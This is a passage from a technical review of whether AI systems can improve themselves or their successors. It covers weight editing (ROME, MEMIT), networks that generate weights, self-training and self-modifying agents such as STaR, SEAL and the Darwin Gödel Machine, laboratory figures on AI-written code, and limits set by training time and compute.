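Here C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text and steers the rank-one edit away from directions that other subjects use heavily. For example, suppose W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), the key is (1, 0), and we ignore C. W retrieves (2, 0) for this key, but the editor wants (2, 3). The formula changes the second row to (3, 1). The key (0, 1) still retrieves (0, 1), but the key (1, 1), which overlaps with the edited key, now retrieves (2, 4) instead of (2, 1).

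The formula covers only the last step. ROME first finds a value, v*, that makes the model say "Paris" instead of "Seattle", using gradient descent on v* but not on any weight. The edited model also gives the new answer to rephrased questions.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts. MEMIT adds

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

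to the matrix, where K₁ contains all the new keys, R contains the gaps between the wanted and current values, and C₀ represents the facts to preserve. It spreads the changes over several layers, which the team chose by causal tracing. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two ways to insert facts while preserving old ones. ROME requires the new value to be exactly right, while MEMIT accepts a small error.

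### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found the right place to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's probability came back when they restored the activity around a given layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at that layer, and scored the edit as

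(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.97 scores 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97.

Edits were generally no more successful where the tracing effect was stronger, though they should have been if the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default layer for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

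ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing effect to predict. This may partly explain the result. But the result also held for other measures of success, a second model and a second set of facts, as well as for MEMIT and for fine-tuning restricted to one or five layers.

Hase and colleagues then tried tasks that more closely resembled causal tracing:

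- making the model give the answer it gave when noise obscured the subject
- erasing the true fact
- making the model more confident in the true fact
- making the model give the true answer even when noise obscures the subject

Across all the tasks and editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation. The relationship was clearest for the last task, which has little practical use. The result for erasing facts is more surprising, since erasing a fact would seem to depend on knowing where it is.

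Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a strong enough edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. The best layer to edit can therefore differ from the layers that store the fact.

Some understanding is still useful for editing. ROME depends on the idea that MLPs store facts under keys, and on the discovery that the last word piece of the subject matters, which Hase and colleagues credit partly to causal tracing. They studied only simple facts in short English prompts, in models of up to 6 billion weights, and thought interpretability would probably improve editing eventually. But their result does show that correctly locating a behaviour need not help an editor choose which weights to change. *CounterMoral* (2026) used ROME to edit models' moral judgements without causal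 tracing, relying instead on the editing software's default layer.

### Damage from repeated edits

An AI that improved itself by editing its weights would need each edit to keep working after later ones. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, all at once with MEMIT and one at a time with ROME.

| Method | New facts answered correctly | Rephrased questions | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
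| No edit | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ROME, one at a time | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT, all at once | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

After 10,000 ROME edits, the model had lost nearly all the unrelated facts it was tested on, and it produced fewer of the new facts than it had before editing. The comparison favours MEMIT, because it can balance all the facts against each other in a single calculation. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a test in which MEMIT also made its edits one by one. Over the course of 2,000 edits, answers about subjects similar to the edited ones became steadily less accurate. MEMIT lost just over a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME did.

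Small side effects from edits accumulate quickly. If each edit preserved 99.9 per cent of some ability and the losses compounded, only about 14 per cent would remain after 2,000 edits. Editing in batches helps if someone knows all the changes in advance, but a system that discovers each improvement only after making the previous one would have to edit in sequence.

### What guides each method, and whether it adds a capability

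Evolutionary merging comes closest to adding a new capability, but the capability it added was a combination of existing skills. Model soups improve the score on a task that the merged models could already do. Adding two task vectors also appears to simply combine what the models have learned. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) finds that the resulting model's internal features are approximately the sum of the features of two models that each have one of the vectors. The Yelp analogy slightly improved a skill that the model already had from Amazon reviews. LASER can change accuracy substantially, but the facts it recovered were in the training data. ROME and MEMIT do add facts that the model lacked, but a person has to supply each one, and knowing a new fact is different from having a new skill.

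None of these methods has clearly produced a skill except by recombining or recovering what the source models had already learned in training. The table shows that most of them depend little on an explanation of the network.

| Method | What guides the change |
|---|---|
| Average of all models | A formula |
| Selective model soup | A search against a validation score |
| Task vectors | A formula, with the strength λ set by a validation score |
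| Evolutionary merging | A search against a score |
| Magnitude pruning | A formula that uses only the size of each weight |
| SparseGPT | A formula that uses the weights and sample inputs |
| LASER | A search against a validation score |
| ROME and MEMIT | A formula that depends on a partial explanation of how MLPs store facts |

People designed every formula and search in the table. Later work gave more of the job to AI, first with networks trained to output other networks' weights and then with language models that write edits.

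A better theory could make explanation more important. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi and Wunder (2025) note that people often edit weights and activations by rules of thumb. They work out mathematically how a prompt affects a transformer's computation, and use the result to turn its information into a reusable weight change. This gives an editor a reason to choose one change over another before testing either, although the information still has to come from the prompt.

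## 2016 to 2026: networks trained to write other networks' weights

A network can also learn how to set weights, instead of applying a formula that people designed. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers of the early 1990s. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) explains that in his 1992 version, a "slow" network learned to produce weight changes for a "fast" one. The changes depended on the context, so the fast network could behave differently from one moment to the next. Gradient descent set the weights of the slow network, which then adjusted the fast network's weights without further training.

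### Passing the error back to the generator

In *HyperNetworks* (2016), Ha, Dai and Le gave the name "hypernetwork" to a network that outputs the weights of another network, called the main network. The hypernetwork's input is a list of numbers, z, that represents whatever the main network's weights should depend on, such as a layer or a task. According to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026), the error passes back through the main network into the hypernetwork during training, and gradient descent adjusts the hypernetwork.

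Suppose a hypernetwork has a single weight a and outputs w = a × z, where z is a number that represents the task, and the main network multiplies its input by w. If a is 1 and a task has z = 2, w is 2. An input of 2 gives 4, but the right answer is 10. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is 2 × (4 − 10) × 2 = −24. Since w rises twice as fast as a, the slope with respect to a is −48. A step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises a to 1.48 and w to 2.96. For another task with z = 3, the same step raises w from 3 to 4.44, although it used no example from that task. This is useful if the two tasks are related in the way their z values suggest.

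Ha and colleagues mainly wanted one small network, a hypernetwork, to generate the weights for many layers of a larger one. Their hypernetworks came close to the best results of the time in language modelling, handwriting generation and translation. In image recognition they were somewhat less accurate than the best networks but had fewer weights to learn. The two networks learned together, so the method still required a training run.

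Graph hypernetworks aim to replace ordinary training. They take a diagram of an architecture and output a full set of weights for it. In 2021 Boris Knyazev and colleagues trained one on about a million architectures. It could then predict all 24 million weights of ResNet-50, an image network that was not among them, in a fraction of a second. With those weights, ResNet-50 correctly labelled 60 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Ordinary training takes even the smaller ResNet-18 to about 94 per cent. Hypernetworks can still help someone train a successor. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers mainly use them to find starting weights and to compare architectures, because the weights they produce are often worse than trained ones.

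### Learning the update rule

A learned optimizer is a small network that replaces the rule for turning slopes into weight changes. Plain gradient descent multiplies each slope by a fixed number, while a learned optimizer uses whatever rule worked well in earlier training runs. It can reduce the number of training steps, but it needs new slopes at each step, so it cannot write a network's weights all at once.

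The largest attempt, VeLO, came from Luke Metz and colleagues at Google in 2022. Training it took the equivalent of about 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for a month. Metz's team reported that it worked well on many tasks without tuning. A year later, Fady Rezk and colleagues tested it independently and found that it did need tuning and reduced the training error no faster than competing optimizers.

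Also in 2022, Irie and colleagues built a network that modifies its own weights as it runs. Schmidhuber's 1993 design changed weights at chosen addresses, but this one changes a whole matrix at once. For each input, the matrix W produces an answer, a key k, a query q and a strength β between 0 and 1. Leaving out a step that rescales k and q, the matrix then becomes

W′ = W + β(Wq − Wk)kᵀ

This is a rank-one edit, much like the one ROME uses to insert a fact. It moves the value that W retrieves for k towards the value it retrieves for q. If W gives (2, 0) for the key (1, 0) and (4, 2) for the query (0, 1), a strength of one half changes the value for the key to (3, 1). W also produces the later keys, queries and strengths, so each edit can affect the edits that follow.

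*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) points out that gradient descent trains only the starting matrix, which therefore contains the initial rule for self-modification. After that, each edit takes little more computation than running the network. Irie and colleagues reported competitive results in learning from a few examples and in playing several computer-generated games. The network had learned to adapt by rewriting its weights, which makes it a working example of self-modification. But training favoured edits that helped within a sequence of inputs, and a new sequence normally begins from the same starting matrix, so the improvements do not build up across sequences.

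### Learning from finished networks

Other generators learn from a collection of trained networks, much as an image generator learns from photographs. For *DeepWeightFlow*, Gupta, Biggs and colleagues (2026) usually trained 100 networks from different random starts, then used flow matching to train a generator to produce similar ones.

Flow matching pairs each weight in a trained network with a random number. Suppose the weight is 1.0 and the random number is 0.2. The value halfway between them is 0.6, and the full change from the random number to the weight is 0.8. The generator receives the halfway values for all the weights and learns to predict the full change for each one. Training repeats this for many pairs and at many points between the two values. To write a new network, a program starts from fresh random numbers and changes them in small steps, following the generator's predictions.

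DeepWeightFlow trains in about ten minutes and generates a network's weights in a few seconds. Its ResNet-18 networks scored 93.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.5 per cent for the networks it was trained on. An earlier generator, RPG, came closer to matching the networks it was trained on, at 95.1 per cent compared with 95.3, but took hours to train and minutes or hours to generate networks.

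The ten minutes do not include training the 100 original networks. DeepWeightFlow also generally needs a separate generator for each architecture and task, and the ResNets it generates need some of the original training data to reset their running averages. The method therefore saves computation only for someone who already has 100 networks of one kind and wants many more.

### New networks or copies

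A generator can produce accurate networks by copying the ones it learned from. Zeng and colleagues tested whether four generators published from 2022 to 2024 do this. Hyper-Representations and G.pt write small image classifiers, HyperDiffusion writes networks that each encode the shape of an aeroplane, and p-diff writes two layers of a larger classifier. For both trained and generated networks, the table gives the distance to the nearest neighbour in the training collection. Smaller distances mean more similar weights.

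| Generator | Weights in the generator | Numbers in its training data | Distance for trained networks | Distance for generated networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | 223 million | 7.1 million | 50.0 | 8.1 |
| G.pt | 378 million | 81 million | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| HyperDiffusion | 1.4 billion | 101 million | 109.5 | 7.0 |
| p-diff | 9.6 million | 0.6 million | 0.3 | 5.4 |

Most of the generated networks were close copies of networks in the training data and made nearly the same predictions or shapes as their nearest neighbours there. Every generator had more weights than there were numbers in its training data, so it had plenty of room to store that data. Adding random noise to trained networks gave results about as new as those of the first three generators, and at least about as good.

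The p-diff networks look more original because p-diff was trained on 300 almost identical snapshots from consecutive steps of one training run. Networks trained separately from scratch were about 44 apart. The p-diff networks also behaved like averages of 16 snapshots, so their slightly higher accuracy probably comes from averaging, as it does in a model soup.

Changing the generators' size, training time or regularization did not solve the problem. HyperDiffusion stopped producing recognizable shapes when Zeng and colleagues added copies of its training networks with the hidden units in a different order. The amount of data does not seem to be the whole explanation. HyperDiffusion learned from 2,749 networks, and an image generator trained on the same number of flower photographs did produce new pictures.

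In September 2026, Piven, Eitan and colleagues published *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*. Their generator treats a network as a graph, so the order of the hidden units makes no difference. They trained it on 10,000 independently trained classifiers of handwritten digits. The generated networks averaged 94.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.9 per cent for the originals.

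To test for copying, Piven and colleagues matched up the networks' hidden units and compared their weights on a scale where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Generated networks scored 0.553 with their nearest original, and the originals scored 0.557 with one another. This is good evidence that the generator was not copying. Networks from an older generator, SANE, were almost as accurate, at 93.9 per cent, but scored 0.94 for similarity.

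In another test, Piven and colleagues found that DeepWeightFlow's method reached high accuracy on small collections by producing near copies of the networks it learned from. Gupta and colleagues had shown that their generated networks differed from noisy versions of the originals, but copying is still a concern when a method learns from only 100 networks.

Trained on 100,000 networks for 20 tasks, a single version of the graph-based generator wrote networks that averaged 82.2 per cent, compared with 83.2 for the originals. It could also write networks with hidden layers half as wide as those in its training data, which averaged 79.0 per cent, or one and a half times as wide, which averaged 82.4. So a generator can produce new networks, but these were small and slightly worse on average than the originals. Piven and colleagues tested only tasks that the originals could already do, and they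 consider writing the weights of large general-purpose models an open challenge.

### From a description to an adapter

A generator that wrote every weight of a large language model would have to output billions of values. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) explains that a generator can write a low-rank edit instead.

Text-to-LoRA, which Rujikorn Charakorn and colleagues at Sakana AI introduced in 2025, turns a written description of a task into a low-rank edit. *PRISP* (2026) describes it as a hypernetwork that maps the description to the two factors of a LoRA adapter for each chosen layer, without gradient-based fine-tuning for the task. It can be trained to reproduce existing adapters. When Charakorn and colleagues did this with nine adapters, the reproductions performed as well as the originals on the corresponding tests.

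*SHINE* (2026) argues that Text-to-LoRA changes a model's style or brings out abilities it already has, while turning a whole document into an adapter can require adding new knowledge. The paper may overstate this difference because it presents a competing generator, but a short task description does contain little information for building a new skill.

Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026), in *Program-as-Weights*, give a fuller account of costs and results. Their system turns a request such as "classify if this is urgent" into an adapter for a small language model with 0.6 billion weights:

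1. A language model with 4 billion weights rewrites the request as a clear description with a few examples.
2. Another model of the same size reads the request and the description, and outputs a set of mixing numbers in one forward pass.
3. The system uses these numbers to combine stored patterns into an adapter with 38.5 million weights.
4. The small model runs with the adapter attached and the description in its prompt.

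The team trained the generator on 10 million examples written by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. Gradient descent adjusted the model in step 2, the stored patterns and the part that mixes them, while the small model stayed fixed. Training took about 72 hours on three GPUs. Writing an adapter takes 0.15 seconds, and the whole process takes 2.33 seconds. The test used requests that did not appear in training.

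| System | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| Small model with a prompt | 9.8% |
| Small model with one trained adapter for all tasks | 52.1% |
| Small model fully fine-tuned on all tasks | 58.4% |
| Model with 32 billion weights and a prompt | 68.7% |
| Small model with Program-as-Weights | 73.8% |

The fine-tuned models had to handle every task with one set of weights, while Program-as-Weights wrote a new adapter for each. A stricter comparison would train a separate adapter for each task. Both the training and test examples came from GPT-5.2. On 1,618 requests from users of a public demo, Program-as-Weights scored 50.7 per cent with a model about one fiftieth the size of the 32-billion-weight model, which scored 51.9 per cent.

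The follow-up system in *Compile by Training* (2026) starts from the generated adapter. Its standard public version then trains the adapter for 100 steps on examples made for the task, so the generator replaces only the early part of training.

### Whether a generator could drive self-improvement

A trained generator can write useful weights for a new network without running gradient descent on it, and nobody has to understand those weights. Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues describe their adapters as opaque. They also tried several more flexible ways to turn the second model's activity into an adapter, but all of them scored worse, and they had no clear explanation for this.

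It is less clear whether such a generator could keep improving. One could generate many networks, keep the best and train the next generator on those, but Gupta and colleagues' results for another image network, ResNet-20, suggest a difficulty. The generated networks scored higher on average than the originals but varied less, so keeping only the best of them would bring a smaller gain. The originals averaged 73.6 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.2, and the generated networks averaged 75.3 with a standard deviation of 0.8. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the best of 100 originals would score about 79 per cent and the best of 1,000 generated networks about 78.

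Later rounds might still find something better. *Text2Weight* (2025) reports that its generator wrote good weights for unseen tasks and also improved networks that had already finished training. But a generator would be a faster way to improve AI only if it beat further training with the same amount of compute, including the compute used to train the generator and the networks it learned from.

A hypernetwork trained on task errors does not have to imitate finished networks, so their quality does not limit it in the same way. But training it requires correct answers and gradients passed back through the main network. Program-as-Weights got its answers from GPT-5.2, which scored 96.1 per cent on the same test. The small model improved a great deal by learning from a model that was already much better at the tasks.

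The generator in Program-as-Weights also depends on the model it writes for. Replacing that small model with a newer one, even of similar size, means retraining the generator. A series of successor models would require retraining each time, unless someone found a generator that could work across models.

*vSFT* (November 2026) comes closest of these systems to self-improvement. It uses a text-to-adapter generator to update an agent's weights repeatedly while the agent is in use. A supervisor gives feedback in words, and the generator turns it into a weight change. SEAL instead has a language model write its own training data, then updates the weights by gradient descent. The generator can make each update much faster than gradient descent, but the supervisor still has to recognize what the agent did wrong. An agent that could judge its own work as well as the supervisor does might not need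 one, but it could still make only the kinds of changes its generator had learned to write.

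## 2022 to 2026: AI systems that help to train their successors

In most self-improvement research since 2022, a language model produces something useful for training, such as worked solutions, training settings or faster code. A developer's ordinary training procedure then sets the weights by gradient descent.

### Learning from reasoning that reaches the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained a language model on its own reasoning. They started with GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, and thousands of questions with known answers but no worked solutions. Their method works as follows:

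1. The prompt contains about ten worked examples, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that led to a right answer and discards the rest.
3. For each question that the model got wrong, the program gives it the right answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads there. If the model succeeds, the program keeps the reasoning and deletes the hint.
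4. Gradient descent fine-tunes the original GPT-J on everything the program kept.
5. The fine-tuned model attempts the questions again, and the cycle repeats until the scores stop rising.

Without the hints, the model can learn only from questions it already answers correctly, so progress ends when it stops solving new ones.

| | Common-sense questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
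| GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On the common-sense questions, STaR came close to a fine-tuned GPT-3, which scored 73.0 per cent and is about 30 times larger. The method needs an answer key, but no information about what any weight does. *RL-STaR* (2024) notes that the theory behind the method's success remained largely unexplored.

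The main weakness is that bad reasoning can reach a right answer. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 40 per cent of questions and guesses on the rest. Lucky guesses then make up 12 of every 52 solutions that the program keeps (23 per cent) if each question has five choices, and 30 of every 70 (43 per cent) if it has two. Zelikman and colleagues left open how to filter out these guesses. A later paper, *EpiCaR* (2026), adds that STaR often improves accuracy but makes calibration much worse, so the model's confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether it is right. Someone who could read the weights might be able to tell sound reasoning from luck, but so could a checker that examined each written step.

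The loop also requires a model that can already solve some problems. GPT-2 couldn't improve this way even on arithmetic, because it produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

### Writing the training data and choosing the settings

People chose the questions and the training settings for STaR. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) gave the model more control over its training. In the paper's method, SEAL, the model writes a "self-edit", which is text that contains training data or training settings. Gradient descent then uses this text to change the weights, so the model does not edit them directly.

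In one experiment, a model with 7 billion weights read a short factual passage and wrote a list of its implications. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the passage and the list with LoRA, then asked it questions without showing it the passage. To teach the model to write better lists, they had it write five for each of 50 passages, trained a separate copy of the model on each list, and kept the list for each passage that led to the best answers. They then fine-tuned the model to write lists like the ones they kept. They repeated this process once, for two rounds in total.

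| Training material | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's first lists | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and lists from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's lists after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After two rounds, the model wrote training material for itself that was slightly more useful than material from GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model. Further rounds brought smaller gains.

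In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose settings for learning visual puzzles, including the learning rate, the number of passes and how to vary the examples. It made five attempts at each of eight test puzzles. Before the model practiced choosing settings, 8 of the 40 attempts led to a correct answer, and afterward 29 did. Settings designed by people led to correct answers on all eight puzzles, but the researchers had picked puzzles that could be solved with those settings.

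SEAL is strong evidence that a model can direct changes to its own weights without understanding them, because the weights are never part of the model's input. Zweiger and colleagues call it infeasible to put them in the model's context. The model is given the passage or puzzle and learns what helps from the scores of the retrained copies. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but that SEAL and the paper's own experiments allow only data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies.

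The improvements don't accumulate well. As the researchers updated the model on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, though it did not collapse completely. This resembles the damage from repeated ROME and MEMIT edits, so leaving the changes to gradient descent does not avoid the problem. Knowing which weights hold the older facts might help to protect them, but Zweiger and colleagues suggest remedies that require much less knowledge of the weights, such as penalizing self-edits that lower the scores on earlier tasks or restricting each change to directions that have little effect on what the model already knows.

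SEAL also requires a lot of computation for its size. Testing one self-edit means training and evaluating a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Each round with 50 passages required 750 such tests and about six hours on two Nvidia H100 chips. Every passage also needs questions with known answers, so the model cannot yet train this way on ordinary text.

### Faster code for training the next model

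An AI system can also make its successor's training more efficient. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator (code that scores other programs). A language model then modifies programs taken from a growing collection. The evaluator runs and scores the results, and the best correct ones join the collection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the variation.

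Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that tells a chip how to carry out one operation. This kernel multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, the company's main family of models. The new version ran 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time, which is the most that any further speedup could have saved.

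A 1 per cent saving is valuable in a very expensive training run but small compared with the usual rate of progress. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that recipes become roughly three times as efficient each year, and a developer would need about 110 separate 1 per cent savings to match that. Other kernels may have more room for improvement. *KernelEvolve* (2025), which describes a similar system at Meta, reports that it sped up production workloads by 1.5 to 2 times and cut development time from weeks to hours.

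AlphaEvolve works on source code that both people and language models can read. It needs no explanation of Gemini's weights, because multiplying two matrices takes the same steps whatever numbers they contain. It does need a good evaluator, which people have to provide. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions.

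### An agent that rewrites everything except its model

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar search to the agent's own code. The system began with a simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, it chose an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent used the logs of its own test results to propose a new feature, then wrote the feature into its own code. The system tested the new version and archived it if it could still edit code.

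The best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, another coding test, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes included editing specific lines instead of whole files, and making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best one.

Self-modification contributed to these gains. In a comparison run where the original agent designed every new version, improvements to the agents could not improve the designer, and progress slowed much sooner. The self-modifying system is a working example of the feedback Yudkowsky described in 2008, and the feedback occurs where he expected it, in readable code written for a purpose.

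But the language model's weights stayed fixed throughout, so the Darwin Gödel Machine belongs to neither the editing route nor the successor route. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits what the agent can do, and they left rewriting the agent's training script to future work because of the cost. Their results suggest that the model matters a great deal. When they gave the best agent a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score rose to 59.5 per cent without further changes to its code. The original agent scored only 19 per cent with the same model, so the better code and the better model worked best together.

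In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the rules for choosing which agent to modify, and the agents could not change them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems with fewer restrictions, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive all of an agent's descendants are, because an agent with a mediocre score may still have good descendants.

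### What the laboratories measure

Each of these experiments automates one part of the work. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much of the whole process their models now do, and these figures depend heavily on the definitions used.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, measured in lines that reach production, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

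Another test measures a skill directly useful for building successors. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. Anthropic warns that these figures do not represent speed-ups of real training, since they depend on how inefficient the starting code is, whereas AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent came from code that experts had already optimized.

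Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed other Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the person's choice 64 per cent of the time. It preferred suggestions from Opus 4.5, a model from five months earlier, 51 per cent of the time. This sample favours the models because the person had made a poor choice in every case. In 127 other moments when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20 per cent of the time.

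Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds at the coding tasks its staff give it. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions, so an outside check would be especially useful.

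In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for about 25 hours, often several at once, for every eight hours a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

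OpenAI's agents still need a lot of help. People intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the text that the agents produce is high-level planning, and people set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

None of these measures requires anyone to read trained weights. The agents write code, run experiments, watch training runs and fix what breaks. The two companies mention human code review, the choice of research directions and the supply of computing power as possible limits on the speed of this work, but not the difficulty of interpreting weights. This omission is only weak evidence that the difficulty doesn't slow the work, because a company may not notice that it lacks knowledge it has never had.

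The training-code results also provide some evidence against the claim that self-improvement requires self-understanding. Successive Claude models have become better at a task that helps to produce the next model, and they have written more of the code that Anthropic uses. This evidence is not conclusive, because people still direct the work and Anthropic's interpretability researchers may have influenced some training decisions.

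### Where the agents fall short

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave leading agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They then had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

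Two papers are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the result fits the laboratories' own accounts, in which the agents are much better at running experiments than at choosing which ones are worth doing.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic appears to contradict it. Agents there worked on whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, and designed every experiment themselves. They were scored on the share of a performance gap that they closed. Two people closed 23 per cent in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents always had a number to improve. The authors who graded the unpublished papers were judging whether the agents had answered a question, which is harder to turn into a number. The agents' result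 also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

The work that AI does not speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If AI makes 80 per cent of the work ten times faster and the other 20 per cent takes as long as before, the whole job gets only about 3.6 times faster. Anthropic has found that human review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code, and OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agent use.

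In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine whether such gains could sustain themselves. They model AI development as a set of feedback loops and describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the product of the elasticities around a loop to be above 1. For example, suppose a 1 per cent improvement in AI makes research 0.5 per cent more productive, and each 1 per cent of extra productivity improves the next AI by 0.8 per cent. The product is 0.4, so the gains shrink with each round, and an initial 1 per cent gain leads to a total gain of only about 1.7 per cent.

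Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They also allow that AI systems may improve more at AI research benchmarks than at other valuable work. In that case, a measure such as the 52× speed-up could keep rising quickly while the models' general ability rose much more slowly.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a similar model for a whole research system, including the people and machines that train and test each successor. The system's behaviour depends on how much a better AI raises research productivity, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and how long an improvement takes to increase research ability. Unreadable weights could affect any of the three. Developers might miss good ideas for the next recipe or have to spend longer on tests because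 they can't read the weights. But there would be a delay even if every weight were readable, because a laboratory has to train the successor before using it.

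## 2023 to 2026: how training time and compute limit the pace of successors

Training a leading AI model takes about three months, and the research before it often takes longer. An AI that improves itself by training successors faces both delays with each new model.

### How long a training run lasts

Epoch AI keeps a table of training runs since 2010, which includes these large language models. The last column here divides each model's compute by the length of its run.

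| Model | Published | Compute (10²⁴ operations) | Days | Operations per day (10²²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 0.31 | 15 | 2 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 | 64 | 4 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 95 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 38 | 89 | 43 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 350 | 90 | 389 |

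Grok 3 used about 17 times as much training compute as GPT-4, but its training run was about as long, so nearly all of the increase came from more and faster chips. The table has no later run of that size. Its newest entry, LG's EXAONE 4.0 from July 2025, took 133 days but used less than a hundredth of Grok 3's compute.

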